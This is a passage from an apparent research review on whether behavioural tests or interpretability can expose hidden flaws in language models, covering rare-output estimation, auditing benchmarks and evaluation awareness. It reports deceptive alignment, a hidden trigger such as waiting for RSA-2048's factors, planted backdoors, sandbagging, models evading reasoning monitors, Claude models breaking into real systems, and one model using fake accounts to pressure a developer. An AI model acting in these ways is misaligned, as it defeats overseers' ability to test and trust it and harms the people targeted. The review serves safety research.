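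Training could unintentionally cause a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center explains that specific higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and the method would need some way to choose which ones to track. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

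The experiments also depend on having an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests learning that distribution from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its testers, but the data has not been shaped to fool them. The center has done little work on this so far.

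### A contest between the two approaches

Even with random weights, the errors in cumulant propagation build up from one layer to the next. With eight hidden layers, its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to improve on its methods in a contest that allowed any approach. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

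The first prize round used networks with 256 units per layer and 32 layers. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a post by the contest's host, AIcrowd, reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that a version of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to second order had about 40 times the mean squared error of plain sampling on the first-round networks. Adding third-order cumulants did not solve the problem, because each doubling of the number of layers multiplied that version's error by a larger factor, first 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8.

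Several teams got better results by combining the two approaches. One team calculated roughly how often each unit would be on, then set the output to zero for units that were almost always off and skipped the ReLU for units that were almost always on. They used samples only for the uncertain units. Another team ran random inputs and used a calculated average from the sixth layer to correct for chance variation in the sample, which made sampling about 2.4 times as efficient.

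On the first round's networks, the known mechanistic methods were more useful as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it. These results don't show that sampling is the best possible method for deep networks, because a better mechanistic method might still exist, and the entrants with the most accurate results had published nothing about their methods when the survey appeared.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

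In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared related methods on transformers with one, two and four layers that had been trained on text. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a given token would get the highest score. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate those probabilities with the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

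Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the model to make harmful replies more common, but these methods alter the inputs. They use gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, make those tokens more common, and correct for the change afterwards.

Another method runs the network on ordinary inputs and records 65,536 sets of activations just before the final scores. It splits each set into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets, and counts how many of them would produce the target token. The count is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

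Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the recombined activations came second, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. This form of importance sampling, like the one Angell and colleagues used, needs white-box access but no explanation of how the network works.

Wu and Hilton still expect that some cases will require analysing the network's internals. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so searching for one would fail. Someone who recognised the function could treat its output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

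The ranking of the methods also depends on the scoring formula. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's formula can't handle. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a real tester wouldn't have those probabilities.

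A proposed score allows estimates of zero, and a new method estimates the probability of a rare event by reaching it in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million, for example, can be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. The method relies on a fitted description of which activations are typical, so any error in that description carries over to the estimate.

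When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did better than recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer recombination for that reason.

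All these experiments concern a single output token and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. A harmful reply usually takes many tokens, and a company worried about one token could block it.

### The conjecture about matching sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that analysis of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Under this "matching sampling principle", every type of network should have an estimation program that works for any setting of the weights, if given a suitable explanation of them. The explanation's length can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. With the same computing time, the program's average error should be no larger than that of sampling.

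The program must also be mechanistic, a term the center has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimate may never rely on unchecked inputs behaving like checked ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic program with no further explanation should estimate it as 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it can correct the rough analysis only for the 100 inputs it checked.

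If the network always outputs 1, the sampler's estimate is right and the mechanistic program's is badly wrong. The center replies that the network must always output 1 for a reason, and that a short explanation of that reason would correct the program's estimate.

A second example shows why the center expects explanations to be enough. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits, in which case the explanation can describe this reuse. Or the output may depend on only the first ten bits, with the circuit happening to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the program can check every combination.

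Mechanistic analysis has the largest potential advantage over testing when events are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once. If she knew about the three conditions and their independence, she could estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million inputs in all. But if she were wrong about independence and the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times her estimate.

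Explanations in this sense are meant for the estimation program rather than for people, so they could be as long as the network's weights and just as hard to read. The max-of-four proofs depended on people understanding the algorithm, which the conjecture doesn't require.

So far, the evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from random networks and other random structures. Wu and colleagues call it bold, noting that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had made the stronger conjecture that a mechanistic method can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. They found several problems where one does, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original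 conjecture, which only requires a mechanistic method to match sampling.

Even if the conjecture is true and an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer could learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, examining them would be no better than testing. The Alignment Research Center describes a plan to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, but an evaluator who receives only the finished weights couldn't do that.

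## Whether looking inside avoids the limits of testing

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that behavioural tests alone will not be enough to judge whether advanced models are safe, and that evaluators will also have to understand the models. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he separates two kinds of test. Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself onto other computers. Alignment evaluations test in what circumstances it would actually try. Hubinger thinks behavioural tests can work fairly well for capability evaluations if evaluators first fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), but he doesn't think they are reliable for alignment evaluations.

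Extra training can reveal what a model is hiding only if the concealment produces errors for the training to correct. Suppose a model can write malware but pretends that it can't. If evaluators train it on examples of malware, each feigned failure counts as an error, and gradient descent changes the weights until the failures stop. Now suppose a model would sabotage its developers' work but behaves well whenever it might be under test. Its behaviour during training is already good, so there is no error to correct. The evaluators could train it to commit sabotage, but that would show only that it can learn to, not whether it would have done so without the training.

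Hubinger lists four kinds of evaluation and the assumption that each one needs:

| Evaluation | Assumption | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model doesn't game the test | Capabilities and alignment |
| Train it on the task by trial and error, then test it | It doesn't avoid trying the actions that training would reward | Capabilities |
| Train it on examples from the same source as the test questions, then test it | It doesn't manipulate how training changes it | Capabilities |
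| Assess how well people understand the model | "???" | Alignment |

He trusts the third kind most. To defeat it, a model would have to predict how changes to its own weights would affect it, which he thinks will stay difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

### Which premises concern finite testing

Hubinger's case against behavioural alignment tests depends on a model being able to tell tests from real use. He argues that a cautious model could always do this by assuming that it is in a test until it sees something the testers couldn't have produced. His example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored when he wrote. A model could behave well until someone gave it the two factors, which it could check by multiplying. The testers couldn't run this test because they couldn't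 find the factors.

This premise is about finite testing. A complete input-output record would expose the model, because it would include the prompt with the correct factors. Hardly any real prompts would contain those factors, so a model this cautious would behave well in nearly all real use as well as in tests. The danger is greater if the model waits for signs that are common in real use and that testers find hard to fake.

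The argument also depends on the model having a reason to game the test. Hubinger has in mind deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim. He thinks deceptive alignment is quite likely, but the limits of testing are not evidence that training produces it.

His point about fine-tuning holds however many tests the evaluators run, because training a model to do something changes its inclination to do it.

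Finally, alignment evaluations are meant to find out what a model would *try* to do, which seems to depend on its goals. Even a complete record of its behaviour can fail to determine those goals, but it would show when the model does harm, and that would be enough for most safety decisions.

Hubinger suggests looking for evidence other than behaviour, such as from mechanistic interpretability applied throughout training to make sure that a model never becomes deceptive. The question marks in the table are his. He wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to measure how well people understand a model.

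### How researchers check an explanation

A mechanistic explanation predicts what will happen if someone changes part of the network. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain attention head carries the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". She runs the model on this sentence, and again with "Anna" in place of "Mary". She then repeats the first run, but replaces the head's activation with the one from the "Anna" run. If she is right, the score for "Mary" should fall. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect as follows, leaving out an average:

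*S* = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x′*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

Here *x* is the original sentence, *x′* is the altered one, *M* is the head's activation and *Y* is the resulting score. If the score for "Mary" falls from 5 in the ordinary run to 2 with the replaced activation, the effect is −3.

The researcher chose both *x* and *x′*, and other sentences could have given a different effect. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. They also searched automatically for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce some behaviour, and repeated each search on 100 random resamplings of the same data. On average, the connections that two circuits had in common made up 56% of all the connections in either. The searches used approximations, so better methods might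 remove some of this variation.

Examining a model's internals can also miss behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger. Suppose that one unit's activation is zero unless the prompt contains a certain date, in which case the unit makes the model write unsafe code. If a researcher replaces the unit's activation on one prompt without the date with its activation on another, she replaces zero with zero and measures no effect. An explanation that leaves the unit out therefore passes the check. To find out what the unit does, she needs a prompt with the date or some other reason to look at that unit.

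Causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation of how a model works at once. It replaces the model's activations with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measures whether the model performs as well as before. Hubinger commented that this requires specifying a base distribution of inputs. If an explanation only has to hold on average over a narrow distribution, he wrote, evaluators still face much the same problem as with behavioural tests. He thought using the model's entire training data would help a lot but might not solve the problem. He also noted that a trivial explanation, which declares every part of the model relevant, would pass.

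A proof can sometimes replace testing a sample of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) mentions work that uses formal verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. Such a proof covers every input in a small region, but a prompt containing the date would probably fall outside that region.

### Many explanations of one small network

Checking an explanation on every possible input does not guarantee that it is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and, apart from some random noise, only four possible inputs.

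They listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 got every answer right. They then tried to label each unit in these 85 circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for units that matched its intermediate steps. To check a match, they took the intermediate value from a run on one input and inserted it into a run on another, both in the algorithm and in the network. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs to try, and a match is perfect if the outputs agree for all of them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

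Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

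The explanations differ less than these totals suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid sets of labels. Two of them differ only in the output unit, which one set labels "not P" and the other "Q and not P", where P and Q are units in the layer before. These labels give different results only when P and Q are both off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs. Other sets conflict more seriously. One labels a unit "the inputs are not both 1" and another labels the same unit "neither input is 1". The unit's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1 and lowest when both are, so the label depends on whether the middle level counts as on or off, a choice that recording all three levels would make unnecessary.

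All the explanations give the right output for all four inputs, so they describe the same policy, but they can differ on anything beyond it. If an unusual input or a fault turned both P and Q off, the output would be 1 according to "not P" and 0 according to "Q and not P", even though both labels passed the same checks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could ask only that it help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists may study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. These are good reasons to accept different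 explanations that make the same predictions, but they don't help an evaluator whose two explanations predict different replies to an untested prompt.

The problem also occurs in language models. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John. He ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers mattered most and how large it was. Pairs of circuits had different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers mattered most, and the next most common was that the late ones did. When he left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time.

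Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens generally also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most of the frequency bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An explanation found on one kind of input can therefore hold for another, but the researchers established this by testing the circuits on both.

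### Components that compensate for removed ones

Removing a component to test whether it matters can mislead, because other components may compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player played. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

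Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from a routine step that rescales the activations. Removing the head makes the activations smaller overall, so this step enlarges what remains.

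If an evaluator removes a component she suspects of causing harmful replies and sees little change, she might wrongly conclude that the component is harmless. She can partly avoid this mistake by holding all later components at their original activations, which shows the component's direct contribution. She could also remove several components at once, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three.

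Behavioural testing doesn't have this problem, because nobody removes heads from a model in ordinary use. Researchers can learn something about the mechanism from the compensation, but the compensation is never part of the policy.

### The argument for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models should start with behaviour rather than with the models' internals. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. If the probe succeeds, researchers may say they have found the model's beliefs. Friedman and Duede object that the probe could equally have found what the model merely accepts, meaning the claims it treats as good enough to act on. In people,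 beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. Telling belief from acceptance therefore requires watching behaviour in many settings.

They take two examples from neuroscience. Nobody who studied only a single ostrich feather would work out that flight exists. Researchers studying how certain fish respond to electrical signals at first used signals that reached the whole body. They realised that prey produces much more local signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tried local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

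This is a strong argument about where to look, and mechanistic researchers can accept it. Williams and colleagues, who defend mechanistic work, also think an internal part explains something only once researchers have shown its effect on the system's behaviour. They mention truth probes that had learned features correlated with truth in the training data but not always elsewhere. A probe can therefore fail on new inputs for the same reason as any other test.

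For behavioural work, Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. By that standard, random prompts are a poor test of the hypothesis that a model has no trigger, because a model with a rare one will usually pass. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context need not continue in another, and they regard this caution as a strength of their approach. But it means their approach does not avoid the limits of finite testing.

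### The comparison with people

Another objection is that nobody asks for this kind of understanding of human beings. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a 2026 position paper, points out that employers fill high-stakes jobs based on behaviour, not brain scans. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully understanding how these drugs work. The paper calls it a double standard to expect more of AI.

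It also reports a small experiment with the model Gemma-2-2B-IT. On data unlike its training data, a probe of the model's activations did no better than chance, with a Brier score of 0.501 (a measure of error in probability forecasts, where 0 is perfect). Forecasts based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104. This is evidence that internal data can generalise worse than behavioural data. It is weaker evidence about mechanistic explanations, because a probe only looks for a pattern that correlates with some property and needn't identify what causes the output.

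People do often trust complicated systems without knowing the mechanism, but a driving examiner who passes someone after 40 minutes relies on much more than those 40 minutes. She knows that human drivers generally want to avoid crashes, and that someone who stops at ten red lights will not speed up at the eleventh because the car behind is blue. Long experience of other people supports these assumptions. Experience of language models gives them much weaker support, since Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to give a model two opposite policies, with the wording of its instructions determining which one it followed. The position paper replies that brains and language models share computational principles, citing a correlation of 0.79 between them in next-word prediction. But two systems that predict words similarly can still respond very differently to a rare phrase.

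Comparing neural networks with medicines works better for average effects than for hidden ones. A trial can enrol patients like those who will later take the drug, and being in a trial can't change how lithium behaves. The scale of use also matters. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake in one operation out of 10,000 may make only one in a career. A chatbot with the same error rate and a billion uses a day would make 100,000 serious mistakes daily, and every copy would share the same weaknesses.

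*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that humans evolved to judge each other by probing for understanding, which is a better strategy than relying only on past performance. For example, a teacher may ask a pupil to explain a method or change the problem slightly. This probing is still behavioural, so it supports using more varied tests rather than looking inside the network.

In some ways networks are easier to judge than people. A tester can restart a model and ask it the same question a thousand times, whereas a person would remember the question. Looking inside is easier too. As McGrath and colleagues note, researchers know the complete causal structure of a network, can read every activation and can intervene as often as they like, although the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Employers may do without brain scans partly because they can't yet learn much from scans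 about how someone will behave at work, which is no reason to ignore internal evidence where it is informative.

According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), bridges and planes are reliable partly because engineers understand the physical principles and design each part accordingly. The paper also warns that understanding how an agent works might not make it predictable if it is much more sophisticated than humans. For example, a chess player can know every rule a stronger program follows and still be unable to predict its next move.

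### What internal evidence can still add

Internal evidence can suggest which untested inputs to try. In the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, anyone who knows how the attention head works can see that the risky inputs are those with three numbers just below the largest, such as 40, 40, 41, 40. A tester with only black-box access might take a long time to notice this pattern. Once she suspects it, she can check it just by running those inputs, even if the explanation behind it is partly wrong.

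Looking inside a network also allows a direct search for triggers. A unit that responds to a date has no effect on prompts without the date, but its weights can still be inspected. A researcher can list the units that stayed at zero throughout the tests, then use gradients to look for inputs that would activate them. If she finds such an input, running the model on it shows what the unit does. Failing to find one is weaker evidence about whether a trigger exists, because many harmless units are probably inactive on any given set of prompts, a trigger may depend on many units together, and someone who planted a trigger could use cryptography to make it infeasible to find.

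The hardest thing to find is a good reason to expect a pattern to continue. Ten thousand correct sums are some evidence that a network will add the next pair correctly. If a researcher also finds that it adds digit by digit, and that nothing else affects the answer, she has a reason that applies to sums nobody has tried. Most circuit explanations don't establish that nothing else affects the answer. They identify parts of the network that are enough to produce a behaviour on the chosen inputs, but the parts they leave out could contain a trigger for different behaviour. To rule that out, an explanation has to account for everything that could change the output. Proofs have done this for very small networks, but in larger ones the small unexplained errors quickly add up.

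Unless an inspection can prove that a problem is absent, its value depends on how often it would find an existing problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a harmful trigger. If her inspection would find 80% of such triggers and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.2%. The 10,000 random tests in the earlier example reduced it only to 0.91%. If the inspection would find only 20% of triggers, finding nothing leaves the chance at about 0.8%.

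She can estimate the detection rate by planting triggers in other models and counting how many the inspection finds. The estimate will be right for her own model only if any trigger in it is about as easy to find as the planted ones. She is again inferring from tested cases to untested ones, although the cases are now mechanisms instead of prompts. This inference may be safer if similar training tends to produce similar mechanisms, but people who plant triggers choose what to plant, and a trigger that arose by accident could have a quite different mechanism.

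## Audits of large language models with and without access to internals

Several groups of researchers have planted hidden problems in language models and counted how many of the problems auditors could find. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's replies during training. The model did this even at users' expense, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. They then gave four teams of human auditors three days to investigate the model, without telling them what it had learned.

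Three of the teams could read the model's weights and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so their success is weaker evidence for examining a model's internals than it first appears. The training data was especially revealing in this case because the researchers had taught the model about reward models' supposed preferences through invented documents, which anyone searching the data could find and read. The successful teams used such searches along with interpretability tools and ordinary prompting, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the weights alone.

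Training data is evidence of where a model's policy came from. It is neither a record of the model's outputs nor a description of its computation, and a company could give it to an evaluator without showing her any of the weights.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues made models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Auditors with black-box access couldn't reliably identify them. But further training brought out the hidden ability, sometimes after a single correct demonstration. This fits Hubinger's view that fine-tuning makes capability tests more trustworthy.

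### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it thousands of times.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others have a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour. One trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had supposedly behaved that way.

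Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, so the group trained them not to. It trained some models only on example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and for others it also marked confessions as bad replies. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most runs, use one additional tool, but it never saw the training data. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The group audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

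Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor samples text from the model:

- With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion drops the chat format altogether and has the model continue a piece of raw text.

Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the auditor received all the results. Petri, another black-box tool, runs its own test conversations with the audited model, and the auditor could read summaries of them.

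| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering alters the model's activations to push it towards honest replies. It hindered the auditor because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these. The other four white-box tools were sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into patterns that people can often label), another kind of steering, a method that reads off which tokens the middle layers already favour, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

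How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the group had trained the target. The next table compares the average success rate with the five white-box tools to the rate with chat alone.

| How the group discouraged confessions | Behaviour planted with documents | Behaviour planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies only | 6.7 points better | Less than 1 point apart |
| Confessions also marked as bad | 3.5 points worse | 3.8 points worse |

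The losses in the bottom row may be partly chance. Each of the four groups of models had 224 audits with chat alone, so the chat-only success rates have a standard error of up to about three percentage points. But that row shows no sign of a white-box advantage, and even in the most favourable group the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones.

### Why the black-box tools did better

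The three best black-box tools in these results all require control over the format of the text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. An outside evaluator who can only type messages would be closer to the 35.5% in the table.

The best tools probably also worked partly by recovering training data. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the group had planted the behaviour with documents, as one would expect if the model was continuing raw text much like the documents it had learned from. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers is a clearer example. Chat alone rarely exposed the favouritism, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. The auditor then claimed to work at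 various AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. It had obtained from the model's outputs the information that had probably helped the three human teams.

The white-box tools may have missed this trigger because three of the five examined activations from 50 general questions about the model, and a model that changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers may do nothing unusual on those questions. None of the tools searched the weights for triggers.

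White-box tools helped in other cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the document-trained version that had seen only good replies, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 audits using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight by showing activity related to AI governance, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

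Sometimes the auditor had the evidence and didn't use it well. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, the autoencoders pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues think better auditors may narrow this gap. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when they ran the experiment, and much stronger ones now exist, so their ranking of tools may not last. The experiment does establish that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically lead to better audits.

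If the best tool, which had a 58% success rate, never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would reduce the evaluator's suspicion from the earlier example's 1% to about 0.42%. For the hardest group of models, where success rates averaged 22.2% across tools, suspicion would fall only to 0.78%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the auditor always had to guess what it was.

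### Planted behaviours and ones that arise in training

These figures apply to real flaws only if planted behaviours resemble ones that arise by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's internal activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, while a tendency that developed over a long training run could be spread more widely. Someone who plants a behaviour also starts with a short description of it, which the auditor can try to guess, whereas an accidental tendency may have no short description.

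Planted behaviours could also be harder to find, though, because the researchers trained these models not to confess. A model with an accidental flaw may have had no reason to learn to hide it, and may show it to anyone who looks in the right place. Detection rates differed widely between the four groups of models, even though all had the same 14 behaviours, so a rate from one kind of training may not apply to another.

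Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and Anthropic found it by searching transcripts of the models' actions. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

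No mechanistic method has matched the scale of this behavioural evidence, which established what the models did in those conversations but not why. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

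### Models that recognise tests

The models in the hacking incidents had been led to believe they were being tested, and this may have made them more willing to break into systems. Evaluation awareness is usually thought to make a model behave better, but a tester who knows that a model can recognise tests still has to find out whether this makes its behaviour better or worse.

When Anthropic's researchers evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model did well on tests for misaligned behaviour but often remarked that it was probably being tested. To measure how recognising a test affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that recognition and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*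 that this work influenced his view of the field.

By suppressing activity inside the model, Anthropic's researchers could keep the prompt the same and change only how the model processed it. Black-box testers couldn't have run this experiment, because if they reword a prompt to look less like a test, the model is answering a different prompt. However, customers don't use the model with suppressed activations, and the suppression may have changed other things as well. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt the original test results and to look for more realistic prompts, but it doesn't measure how often the unaltered model misbehaves in real use.

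Newer models still show signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training, which roughly means that a model reasons about how it is being judged as well as about its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

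*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and the institute agree that it was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply different policies outside the tests.

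More realistic tests could help to settle such disagreements. OpenAI now also tries to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Another option is to look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. This will matter more if models write down fewer of their thoughts, because testers will then be able to conclude less from the absence of any remark about being tested. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

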